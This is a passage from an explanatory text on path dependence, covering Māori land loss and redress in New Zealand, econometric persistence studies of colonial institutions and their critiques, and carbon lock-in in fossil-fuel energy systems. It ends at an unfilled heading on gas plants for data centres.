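Some of the later losses remained avoidable for even longer. In 1900 Parliament gave Māori more control over their remaining land through local councils, and new sales stopped. Settlers complained that the councils were slow to lease land, and from 1905 Parliament weakened the system. By 1930 Māori had lost nearly four million more acres, although their leaders had almost unanimously opposed further sales.

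The settlers and Māori were competing for the same land, unlike Puffert's farmers, who could all have gained from a better agreement. Many settlers would have lost from any policy that left the Waikato to its owners, and they had enough votes to block one. Mahoney argues that bad institutions last because a powerful group supports them, and this fits New Zealand after 1860 better than a failure to coordinate does.

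### Redress since 1975

Māori objected from the start, through petitions, lawsuits, inquiries and their own parliaments. Ngāi Tahu's *Claim History* counts at least a dozen commissions, courts and other inquiries that upheld the tribe's complaints before 1991, with little result. In 1975 Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the government had broken the Treaty's principles, and in 1985 it let the Tribunal examine events as far back as 1840. The Tribunal can usually only make recommendations, but its findings greatly strengthened tribes' position in negotiations.

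In 1991 the Waitangi Tribunal concluded that the government had acted "unconscionably" towards Ngāi Tahu in buying 34.5 million acres for £14,750 and leaving the tribe with 35,757 acres. The 1998 settlement included an apology, the return of some land, and NZ$170 million, or about $5 for each acre lost. By 2018 the government had agreed to about $2.2 billion in financial redress across all settlements, which is less than it spends in two weeks. Still, the money has changed what some tribes can do. Ngāi Tahu has invested its share in property, fishing and tourism, and now has assets worth well over a billion dollars.

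The Māori population has also recovered. In the 2023 census, 978,246 people reported Māori descent, according to maorilanguage.info's *FAQ about Māori Population*, compared with about 42,000 Māori in 1896. Māori still have worse outcomes on average than other New Zealanders, and in 2012–14 their life expectancy was about seven years shorter.

By the 1970s few children in Māori families were growing up speaking Māori. In 1982 Māori families began opening preschools that taught entirely in the language, and it became an official language in 1987. In 2023 about 214,000 people said they could speak it. That is only about 4 percent of the country, but the language no longer looks likely to disappear within a generation or two.

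Māori also have far more political influence than in 1872. After the 2023 election they held about a quarter of the seats in Parliament, more than their share of the population. Māori do not all agree about the Treaty. David Seymour, who leads the ACT party and has Māori ancestry, promoted a bill to define the Treaty's principles in a way that emphasised Parliament's power to govern and equal rights for individuals. Opponents said it would remove the promises made to tribes. Tens of thousands of people marched to Parliament against the bill in November 2024, and all parties except ACT voted it down in April 2025, by 112 votes to 11.

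The coalition government that includes ACT has since reduced the Treaty's role in other ways. It removed school boards' duty to give effect to the Treaty and began a review of the Tribunal. Both policies are in dispute ahead of the election due by the end of 2026. New Zealand has no supreme constitution that protects the Treaty, so a simple majority in Parliament can undo most of the legal gains made since 1975. Restoring the land would be much harder, because most of it now belongs to private owners and the Tribunal generally cannot recommend that the government take it from them.

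## How strongly do colonial institutions still shape former colonies?

Māori still do not own most of the land they lost, so the effects of colonisation in New Zealand are easy to trace. They are harder to trace in many other former colonies, where the foreign rulers left generations ago and later governments rewrote the laws. Economists have tried to find out which effects remain by using persistence studies, which test statistically whether a historical event still affects outcomes today.

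### How a persistence study works

Comparing rich and poor former colonies is not enough to show the lasting effects of colonial institutions, because colonisers chose where to go and what to do there. If a colonial power had forced people to work in its mines only in regions that were already poor, those regions might be poor today even if forced labour had no lasting effect. Studies of these effects therefore need to compare places that colonisers treated differently for nearly arbitrary reasons.

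A colonial border can help test whether colonial institutions still shape a region. Suppose officials drew the border through an area where people lived in much the same way, then treated the two sides differently. If the sides differ today, that treatment is a likely cause.

Another method uses an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. For example, a lottery might give some children free places at a school. If winners stay in school two years longer on average than losers and later earn 10 percent more, each extra year raises earnings by about 5 percent. This estimate would be wrong if winners also received cash, because the lottery would then affect earnings in a second way.

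### Settler mortality

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, used the death rates of early Europeans in the colonies as an instrument for the quality of institutions today. They shared a Nobel prize in 2024, partly for this work. They argue that where Europeans could expect to survive, many settled and demanded the secure property and limits on government they had at home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, the colonisers more often set up extractive states, meant mainly to transfer wealth to the colonising country. Both kinds of institution, they argue, outlasted colonial rule.

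Europeans knew where settlers were likely to die. Of the settlers the Sierra Leone Company sent in 1792–93, 72 percent died within a year. A British committee decided against sending convicts to an island in the Gambia River because too many would die there, and the convicts went to Australia instead.

The study covers 64 former colonies. Its mortality figures are mostly for soldiers, with some for bishops and sailors. It measures institutions using a commercial rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe investors' property is from government seizure.

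| Deaths per 1,000 Europeans a year | Former colonies | European share of population, 1900 | Protection from seizure, 1985–95 | Typical income per person, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 65 | 14 | 32% | 7.9 | $7,300 |
| 65 to 78 | 18 | 26% | 6.5 | $4,400 |
| 78 to 280 | 17 | 8% | 6.0 | $2,300 |
| 280 or more | 15 | 0.5% | 5.9 | $1,300 |

The estimate works like the lottery calculation, but with logarithms. Where death rates were about 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale), the protection rating today is 0.61 points lower and the logarithm of income is 0.573 lower. Dividing 0.573 by 0.61 gives 0.94, the estimated effect of one extra point of protection on the logarithm of income. Chile was more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria. On this estimate, institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold, which Acemoglu and colleagues call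 an upper bound.

In an earlier version, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) estimated that institutions explain about three quarters of the income differences between former colonies. That estimate measures how much institutions matter, not how firmly colonial history fixed them. Settler mortality explains only 27 percent of the variation in the rating. The rating also doesn't reflect whose property a government protected in the past. New Zealand counts as a success in these data, although its settlers' Parliament helped to take Māori land.

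The calculation depends on settler mortality affecting present income only through institutions. But malaria might also keep a country poor by making its own people ill. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that adults who grew up with malaria and yellow fever were largely immune. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers in the British army died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers. Allowing for malaria today lowers the estimated effect of institutions from 0.94 to 0.69, but it remains statistically significant. In 2004 Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued that settlers may have brought education and skills rather than good institutions. This is hard to rule out, because the same people brought both.

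The pattern is also weaker among the deadliest places, which were mainly in Africa. Among African countries alone, the estimated effect is no longer statistically significant with the main rating. In the table, protection hardly differs between the two groups with the highest mortality, yet typical income is more than 40 percent lower in the deadlier one.

David Albouy (2012) disputed the mortality figures. He pointed out that the data assigned 36 of the 64 countries death rates from other countries, often on doubtful evidence. He also objected to combining figures for soldiers in barracks with figures for soldiers on campaign, who died at higher rates. When he allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions became too weak to support any estimate of how institutions affect income.

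In their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) agreed that a few extremely high death rates could distort the result, but found that limiting their influence did not change it. They also argued that Albouy had discarded more than half of the sample without good reason and classified campaigns inconsistently. Their original article had already reported similar results without the borrowed figures. Some errors also worked against their theory. Ethiopia's figure, for example, came from a short, well-managed campaign and so understated the danger to settlers. Still, the result depends too much on which nineteenth-century records are trusted to measure colonial influence precisely.

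### The Peruvian mita

A comparison within one country avoids many of these problems. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied the mita, a forced-labour system that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. It required more than 200 Indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some had to travel 1,000 kilometres. Every community inside the mita's boundary owed the same share, while those outside owed nothing.

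Officials chose the area by its distance from the mines and its altitude, because they believed only highland people could survive hard labour at over 4,000 metres. Much of the boundary follows the edge of the Andes, where the land and the people change abruptly. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru that cuts across the mountains, where the average height of the land is the same on both sides. Just before the mita began, Spanish inspectors had assessed how much tribute each district could afford, and their assessments were nearly the same on either side.

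In 2001, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25 percent less than those across the boundary. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children in the former mita districts, in a region where 40 percent of children were stunted. The stunting result is more secure because it uses the heights of up to 159,000 schoolchildren, and 11 of Dell's 12 main estimates of it were statistically significant, though some only marginally. The consumption survey covered fewer than 1,500 households, and its result stays about the same size but is no longer significant when Dell controls for location most flexibly.

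Dell also investigated how a system that ended in 1812 could still affect people in 2001. Spanish officials had discouraged haciendas (large estates with a resident workforce) inside the mita area because landowners would have competed with the mines for labour. In 1689 the average mita district had one hacienda, and Dell estimates that it would have had about 11 more without the mita. After independence, Peru abolished the communal landholding that was usual in mita districts but gave peasants no enforceable titles in its place. Land seizures, revolts and cattle theft followed and continued into the twentieth century.

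Landowners outside the area had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied for roads. Peru dissolved the haciendas after 1969, but the roads remain. Paved roads reach 40 percent of the districts outside the old boundary and 18 percent of those inside it, where farmers are also less likely to sell any of their crops. Dell argues that peasants without a powerful landlord had even less protection from the state, but she does not present the landowners as benefactors.

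This is good evidence of path dependence, but much of the damage looks repairable. Mita districts seem to have had lower literacy in 1876 and less schooling in 1940, but by 2001 there was little sign of a gap in schooling, because nearly every child in the region could attend school. Minor local roads no longer differ either, perhaps because of a World Bank programme that began in 1997. People in the poorer districts clearly want better road connections, but they have lacked the money and influence to get them built. In 2004 more than 10,000 people demonstrated in the mita district of Ilave. Protesters accused the mayor of breaking his promise to pave the access road, and lynched him.

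The gap may also overstate the harm, because people moved. Imagine two villages, each with 50 families who earn 8 and 50 who earn 12. If 20 of the better-off families flee from the first village to the second, average income falls from 10 to 9.5 in the first and rises to 10.3 in the second. The first village's average is now 8 percent lower than the second's, although no family earns less than before. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47 percent fewer surnames in mita districts today, which they interpret as a trace of past migration. Parish records from 1689 also suggest that many people had left for districts outside the boundary. If those who fled were more productive, and their descendants still are, some of the difference Dell measured comes from where families live rather than from lasting damage to the places they left.

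### Rubber, sugar and railways

Other cases show that the effects of extraction depend on what the colonisers built. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero studied the north of the Congo Free State, where King Leopold II of Belgium let private companies collect rubber by force. They compared people on either side of the old concession borders, which officials had drawn arbitrarily. People inside the former concessions are now less educated, poorer and less healthy. Their village chiefs are more often hereditary and provide fewer public services. This fits with the companies' practice of ruling through chiefs who met their rubber quotas. But people inside are more trusting and more willing to share income.

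In the nineteenth century, the Dutch forced villagers on Java to grow sugar cane and built factories to process it. Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (2020) that places near these factories are now richer, more industrial and better educated than similar places where the Dutch could have built a factory but did not. Villages that had to grow cane also have more schools than those just outside a factory's catchment area.

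The Javanese result shows that roads, factories and schools can remain useful after the system that produced them has gone, whereas the rubber companies left little that anyone could use. It does not show that colonisation made Java richer, because both groups of villages were under Dutch rule and nobody can observe how Java would have developed without it.

Colonial railways allow a more direct test of path dependence. In *History, Path Dependence and Development* (2017), Remi Jedwab, Edward Kerby and Alexander Moradi studied the line that Britain built from the Kenyan coast to Lake Victoria around 1900, mainly to reach Uganda. European settlers took up land near the railway, and towns grew up to serve them. After independence in 1963, most of the settlers left and the railway declined. The towns lost both of their original advantages but remained Kenya's main towns.

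Jedwab and colleagues think that people kept investing in the existing towns because they expected others to do the same. Like the American portage towns, these towns are an example of path dependence without clear evidence of harm.

### Neighbours are not independent evidence

The most general criticism of persistence studies is that they can underestimate their margins of error, because nearby places tend to resemble each other in climate, religion, income and much else. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 villages in 10 valleys, and all the villages in a valley are alike. She effectively has 10 observations, and if she treats them as 100, she will underestimate her margin of error by a factor of about three. A result that seems to be five times its margin of error is then only about 1.6 times it, which could easily be chance.

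Geographic trends cause a related problem. If income rises from south to north, it will correlate with anything else that rises in that direction, even if the two are unconnected.

The economist Morgan Kelly tested how often such problems could explain published findings. He replaced the historical variable in each study with spatial noise, random numbers generated so that nearby places get similar values. If the noise predicts present incomes as well as the real history does, the history explains very little. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) examined 27 studies from leading journals and found that noise often fitted the data better than the real variable. Kelly later applied a more formal version of the test, described in Kelly (2021), to 20 studies, and few did much better than noise.

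In Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020), simple controls for location also typically cut the estimated effects in 25 studies by more than half and left most of the well-known results statistically insignificant. Conley and Kelly have since developed a method that deals with trends and similar neighbours together, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024).

This criticism affects some studies more than others. Research using settler mortality is vulnerable because climate, disease and European settlement vary together across whole continents. When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for countries sharing a disease environment, their results changed little, but that check covers only some of the ways in which neighbouring countries are alike. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory remains plausible, but the figure of 0.94 is unreliable.

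Dell's study is stronger, because she compares places close to the boundary and already controls for gradual changes across the map. However, she treats neighbouring districts as independent when she calculates the margin of error for living standards, which may make it too small. The difference in stunting is still fairly good evidence of a lasting effect, and the difference in consumption is suggestive. The early contrast in haciendas is large and has a documented cause. In Kenya, the towns clearly survived, but it is harder to tell how much of their early growth was due to the railway rather than to good farmland nearby.

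Correlating conditions at two distant dates can also obscure what happened in between. A gap in income today might have existed since 1700, or it might have opened in the 1970s for unrelated reasons. The historian Gareth Austin (2008) called this problem the "compression of history". He was criticising a companion article in which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that colonisation had reversed the fortunes of once-rich regions, but the point also applies to their work on mortality. Austin also objected that such studies leave Africans out of their own history. African farmers in colonial Ghana, for example, built one of the world's largest cocoa industries mostly on their own initiative, although Acemoglu and colleagues classify the colony as extractive.

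Dell's evidence from 1689, 1845, 1876 and 1940 partly answers this objection, and also shows why the intervening years matter. The share of the rural population living on haciendas nearly doubled between 1845 and 1940, and much of the violence in mita districts came more than a century after the mita had ended. The Peruvian government might have prevented that violence by giving peasants secure land titles in the 1820s.

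### What outlasted colonial rule

Formal colonial rule was much easier to end than its effects. Most of Asia and Africa became independent in the three decades after the Second World War, including 17 African countries in 1960 alone. Some countries had to fight long wars for independence, as Algeria did against France. But in most colonies the rulers were a small minority who depended on local soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and who could go home.

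Most of the borders that colonial powers drew in Africa have stayed in place. In 1964 African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited, although many of these divided a single people between countries. Any government that claimed land from a neighbour would have invited claims on its own. Only a few new states have broken away since then, such as Eritrea in 1993 and South Sudan in 2011.

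State structures often survived as well. The political scientist Crawford Young, whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, wrote that the new states inherited the colonial regime's routines. In Latin America, where independence came in the early nineteenth century, Spain's monopolies and trade regulations remained for most of that century. Guatemala reintroduced forced labour for its coffee estates and kept it until 1945, and Mobutu Sese Seko brought forced labour back in Zaire, the former Belgian Congo.

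Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why colonial institutions persist. New leaders who inherit a state built for extraction can profit from it at once, while independent courts and limits on their own power are costly to set up. If only a few people control the state, each gets a larger share of what it takes. People who have invested under one set of rules will also defend them. These are examples of the increasing returns and powerful supporters that Pierson and Mahoney describe, and they apply even if the new rulers have no loyalty to the old ones.

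Land ownership and exports changed more unevenly. Peru broke up its haciendas, and in Kenya much of the settlers' land passed to African owners, though some went in large blocks to people close to the new government. Zambia still earns most of its export income from copper, as it did under British rule, because the mines, smelters and railways were already there and the ore is valuable. But Ghana now earns more from gold and oil than from cocoa.

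Some countries have also left the course that colonial rule set for them. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that their results do not make today's institutions inevitable, citing South Korea's reforms in the 1960s. Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945, so the North and the South had the same colonial past. The South is now among the world's richer countries and the North among its poorest, which suggests that what their governments did afterwards explains much of the gap.

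Decolonisation did least for the original inhabitants of countries where settlers had become the majority. In Australia, Canada and the United States, independence transferred power from London to the settlers and their descendants, who intended to stay. These countries are among the richest former colonies in the settler-mortality data, but their colonised peoples have the least prospect of governing the whole country again.

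## Why has it been so hard to stop burning fossil fuels?

Many colonial institutions lasted because the people who profited from them could defend them. Fossil fuels have such defenders too, but billions of other people also depend on coal, oil and gas for heat, light and transport. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that technologies and institutions had developed together around these fuels and were keeping out alternatives, including some that seemed to save money. He called this carbon lock-in and described it as persistent rather than permanent. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016) divide it into long-lived equipment, institutions and habits, each of which makes the others harder to change. When they wrote, fossil fuels supplied roughly 80 percent of the world's energy.

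### A coal plant and everything around it

Large coal plants owe their position partly to a contest in the 1880s between direct and alternating current. Thomas Edison's first electricity system, which opened in New York in 1882, used direct current, which could travel less than two kilometres, so a city would have needed many small generators. George Westinghouse's alternating current could travel much farther, and once it had won, companies could build large stations near the coal and sell power to distant cities. Unruh describes a feedback loop in which larger systems made electricity cheaper, people bought more appliances, and governments approved more plants to meet the demand.

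A finished power plant has a cost advantage over anything that might replace it. Suppose power from a new coal plant costs $70 a megawatt-hour, with $40 to repay construction and $30 for fuel and staff, while power from a new wind farm costs $60. A company that has built neither should choose wind. If the company already has the coal plant, it can't get the construction money back, so it compares $30 with $60 and keeps burning coal. If the plant emits one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, a carbon tax would have to exceed $30 a tonne to make switching to wind cheaper. The world would benefit from the switch if a tonne of CO2 does more than $30 of damage, but the owner doesn't pay for that damage.

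Seto and colleagues cite an assessment that a carbon tax might have to be as high as $100 a tonne to get a coal plant replaced early. For petrol cars, the figure was over $1,000 a tonne, so a carbon tax is a poor way to get people to scrap cars they already own.

The plant also affects what other people own and know. A railway from the mine to the plant is worth little if the plant closes, so the railway's owner also has reason to defend coal. Engineers train on the existing technology, unions protect the jobs it provides, and students prefer courses that lead to those jobs. Banks lend most readily to firms with collateral and a record of repaying debt. According to Unruh, companies in the United States paid for nearly 90 percent of their investment between 1952 and 1995 out of their own cash. Successful firms tend to spend that money on what they already do well.

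Regulators had similar reasons to prefer familiar equipment. Many governments treated electricity as a natural monopoly, and their policies made the modest returns on power plants almost free of risk. An official who approves an untested technology might lose her job after a blackout, but nobody would blame her for approving another coal plant. Some regulators also go on to work for the companies they oversaw.

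Like Pierson, Seto and colleagues think that powerful groups deliberately write rules that will be hard to change. Such rules can also favour clean energy. Germany passed a law that gave people a reason to invest in renewable power, and the new industry soon had its own lobbyists. The traditional power companies tried and failed to get the law overturned, which reassured investors and led to faster growth.

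### Roads and driving habits

In 1885 the petrol engine looked less promising than steam or electricity for powering a carriage. It was noisy, dirty and dangerous, but petrol was very cheap because refiners produced it as a by-product of lamp oil. Once carmakers had settled on the petrol engine, governments built roads and taxed fuel to pay for more of them, and the new roads encouraged more driving. People then moved to places they could reach only by car. Street layouts can last for centuries, far longer than any car or power plant.

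Attempts to change how people travel have had limited success. Seto and colleagues cite a review of 77 studies of such attempts. Fewer than a fifth had strong methods, and only half of those found that people drove less. In one experiment, drivers given a free one-month bus pass were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired, but it is doubtful that such effects last. People seem more open to change when something has already disrupted their routine. In a study of 14,000 Brussels residents, those who had recently moved house were more likely to apply for energy subsidies.

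Equipment is probably a bigger obstacle than habit. A commuter with an electric car can keep almost the same routine, but one who lives in a suburb without buses can't easily stop driving, even if she wants to.

### How much CO2 existing equipment will emit

Researchers measure the lock-in of equipment by estimating its committed emissions, the CO2 it will emit if it runs for its normal lifetime. They multiply each plant's yearly emissions by the years it has left. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year and normally lasts 40 years has committed emissions of 160 million tonnes when it opens, and 60 million when it is 25 years old. Seto and colleagues' rule of thumb is that every 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity, or 12 of gas, commits the world to about a billion tonnes.

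The answer depends heavily on the lifetime assumed. Seto and colleagues report these figures for all the power plants in the world at the time of the estimate:

| Assumed lifetime of each plant | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future emissions, billion tonnes of CO2 | 98 | 307 | 578 |

In 2010 Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews made the first global estimate of the carbon dioxide that existing vehicles, factories and buildings, as well as power plants, would emit before they were retired. They arrived at 496 billion tonnes, enough to bring warming to about 1.3°C above pre-industrial levels. They concluded that the sources of the most dangerous emissions had not been built yet, so the world could still avoid those emissions by building something else.

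By 2018 that was no longer true of the 1.5°C target. Dan Tong, Davis and colleagues estimated that even if nobody built any more equipment that burned fossil fuels, existing equipment would emit 658 billion tonnes, about 41 percent of it in China, as Davis explained to Leahy (2019). Power plants already planned or under construction would add 188 billion. At the time, scientists thought the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world could still emit and have a 50 to 66 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, was only 420 to 580 billion tonnes.

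The budget has since shrunk to 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions, according to The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, and only 30 billion for an 83 percent chance. Scientists revise these figures as they reassess how much people have already warmed the planet, so a gap of 20 billion tonnes between estimates is not surprising.

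We can use the 2018 estimate to work out a rough minimum for today's committed emissions. The world has emitted about 335 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 since the start of 2018. Even if all of it came from equipment that existed then, that equipment would still have more than 300 billion tonnes left to emit, and newer plants and cars would add to this. The older equipment's share alone is at least twice the remaining budget for 1.5°C. It is less than the 1.7°C budget, which is 510 billion tonnes according to HeadTopics' *Globale CO₂-Emissionen sinken um 0,4 Prozent auf 38,2 Gigatonnen* (2026), but newer equipment may take up much of the difference.

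Committed emissions are a forecast of what owners will do if nothing changes. Britain got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant in 2024. Most of its coal plants were decades old, so closing them was fairly cheap, and a national carbon tax made them more expensive to run. China's coal plants are much younger, and their owners would lose more money by closing them.

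### What inventors choose to improve

Research can also favour an older technology, because a small improvement to a product that sells widely earns more than a large improvement to one that hardly sells. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues built a model in which researchers choose between clean and dirty technologies according to profit. If the dirty technology starts ahead, researchers keep improving it, and the clean one falls further behind.

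A simplified example shows why delaying a subsidy for clean power research makes it more expensive. Suppose dirty power costs 6 cents a unit and clean power 12, and a year of research on either lowers its cost by 5 percent. If the government pays researchers to work only on clean power, clean power will be as cheap as dirty power after about 14 years. Researchers will then choose clean power without being paid to, and the government can end the subsidy. If the government waits ten years, research will meanwhile have lowered the cost of dirty power to 3.6 cents, and clean power will need almost 24 years of subsidised research to catch up.

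In the full model, the government has to keep intervening unless clean energy can easily replace dirty energy, in which case a temporary policy is enough. The model's best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax high enough to redirect research on its own would be needlessly expensive.

Aghion and other colleagues tested these ideas on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They compared patents for combustion engines (dirty) with patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars (clean) across 80 countries, and used differences in fuel prices to see how price affected what firms patented. When fuel was 10 percent more expensive, firms produced about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms that had mostly patented combustion engines tended to keep doing so, and firms also tended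 to patent the same kind of technology as nearby inventors.

They then simulated what it would take for the industry's stock of clean patents to overtake its stock of dirty ones. With fuel prices 40 percent above their 2005 level, this took about 15 years. The simulation assumes that firms would respond to a large, lasting price rise as they had to smaller ones, and a patent doesn't always lead to a car that people want to buy. Still, the study is good evidence of path dependence, because the researchers observed both the effect of a firm's history and how higher fuel prices can counteract it.

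### Waiting for other countries

Climate change is often described as a collective action problem between countries. Suppose a country can avoid emitting a tonne of CO2 for $50, and that the tonne would do $200 of damage worldwide, 5 percent of it in that country. The country would spend $50 to save itself $10. If 20 such countries each avoided a tonne, each would spend $50 and save $200, but any one of them would be $40 better off if it did nothing while the other 19 still cut their emissions.

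Politicians use this argument. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which was agreed later that year. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States has since left that agreement.

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that free-riding explains less than people think. They found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and concluded that the main conflict is within each country, between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose. Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied that this evidence doesn't rule out free-riding. Like the shopkeepers who open on Sundays, a country that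 gains by free-riding whatever others do has no reason to react to their choices.

Both accounts may be partly right. Free-riding explains why a government might do too little, but not why governments were spending about $200 billion a year on subsidising fossil fuels when Unruh wrote. A country gains nothing from wasteful subsidies, even if every other country has them, so domestic politics explains them better. Free-riding should also matter less as clean energy becomes cheaper, because a country has reason to cut emissions alone if doing so saves money.

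### The climate lobby

Climate policy imposes large costs on a few industries and spreads its benefits over everyone, including people not yet born. As Unruh points out, a few large companies can organise much more easily than billions of people who each have a little to gain. The sociologist Robert Brulle found that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress about climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Fossil-fuel companies, electric utilities and transport firms outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one.

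Spending alone doesn't show that lobbying worked. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates its effect on a bill to cap US emissions, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Some companies expected to gain from the bill and lobbied for it, while others lobbied against it. The paper uses share prices to estimate what each company stood to gain or lose, and concludes that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is a substantial effect, but on this estimate the bill might well have failed without any lobbying.

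### Real uncertainty and promoted doubt

Clarke lists genuine ambiguity as one reason for the delay, and climate science did have some. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Scientists could not narrow that range much for 40 years, mainly because they did not know how clouds would respond to warming. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, thought it would take a decade or more to detect the human effect unequivocally. By 1995 it said the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the global climate.

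A reasonable person in 1990 could therefore doubt that people had already warmed the planet. It was much harder to doubt that continuing to burn fossil fuels would warm it, because the basic physics was well established. Uncertainty about how much the planet would warm was also a weak reason to wait, since the warming could as easily be worse than expected as better.

Some companies and trade groups encouraged the public to think that scientists knew much less about climate change than they did. In 1995 advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions, told its members that the science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". The coalition kept questioning climate science in public. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens recognised uncertainties in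 climate science.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined the temperature projections that ExxonMobil's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent of these were consistent with later warming, depending on the method of comparison. The company's scientists predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, about as much as independent scientists did, and correctly expected the human effect on climate to become detectable around 2000. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions.

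ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it knew about climate change and misled the public. Its scientists published much of their climate research in journals, and some of the projections came from outside researchers, so the company wasn't hiding a discovery that only it had made. But this doesn't excuse its public statements, which contradicted what its own scientists were telling it.

Nobody has measured how long this campaign delayed cuts in fossil fuel use. It probably did the most harm in the United States, where opinion on climate change divided along party lines. Organised denial was much less common in Japan and Germany, but they also went on burning coal for decades, so doubt was not the main obstacle everywhere.

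### Cheaper solar, wind and batteries

The increasing returns that once favoured coal now help its competitors. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, to 4.3 cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity from new onshore wind farms cost 3.4 cents, and the cost of large batteries fell by 93 percent. German subsidies created an early market for solar panels, Chinese manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and lower prices attracted buyers who needed no subsidy.

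Where new solar or wind costs less than the fuel and upkeep of an old coal plant, the owner can save money by closing the plant early. The comparison is harder after dark, when the replacement has to include batteries or another source of power.

In the first half of 2025, renewables produced more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time, according to the research group Ember. The International Energy Agency (IEA) finds that solar and wind now meet more than half of new electricity demand. It expects the world to add almost 4,800 gigawatts of renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, 57 percent more than in the previous six years (HeadTopics, *Global Fossil Fuel Emissions Set to Fall 0.4 Percent in 2026*, 2026). But when clean sources meet only part of the growth in demand, fossil fuels usually meet the rest.

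Global emissions have levelled off but not begun a clear decline. The Global Carbon Project (2025) found that total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation, had grown by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.9 percent in the decade before. Researchers expect these changes in 2026:

| Source of CO2 | Expected change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oil | −1.9% |
| Gas | −0.3% |
| Coal | +0.6% |
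| All fossil emissions | −0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes |
| Total including land use | up from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes |

This would be the first fall in fossil emissions since the pandemic in 2020. However, it depends on a drop in oil emissions, which came after the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil much more expensive. Coal produces more CO2 than gas, so if oil emissions had stayed level, the total would have risen slightly. According to The Straits Times, the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré said emissions would probably rebound when the oil crisis ends, as they did after the financial crisis and Covid-19.

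Unruh (2002) thought that countries might need an outside shock to escape carbon lock-in. The effect of a shock seems to depend on how governments respond. After the oil crises of the 1970s, France invested heavily in nuclear power, which grew from 25 to 75 percent of its electricity between 1980 and 2012, while Britain's nuclear share grew only from 12 to 19 percent. The current oil crisis could have a lasting effect if people who bought electric cars to save on fuel keep them once petrol is cheap again.

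Some individual countries show better signs of lasting change. Forty countries have reduced their fossil emissions over the past decade while their economies grew. China produces almost a third of the world's fossil CO2, and its emissions are expected to fall by 0.9 percent in 2026 after two years of flat or falling emissions, according to HeadTopics' *Global Fossil Fuel Emissions Projected to Fall 0.4 Percent in 2026* (2026). India's emissions, however, are rising by 4.4 percent because its demand for energy is growing faster than its supply of clean power.

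This is still much slower than climate targets require. *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) summarises a UN Environment Programme report that compared the cuts countries have promised with those needed to keep peak warming to about 1.7 or 1.8°C.

| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest peak still possible | 18% | 45% |
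| If countries fully keep their latest pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Under current policies, the world would warm 2.8°C by 2100. The gap between policies and pledges has narrowed since the previous report, but mostly because the UN no longer counts the pledge the United States abandoned.

### New gas plants for data centres

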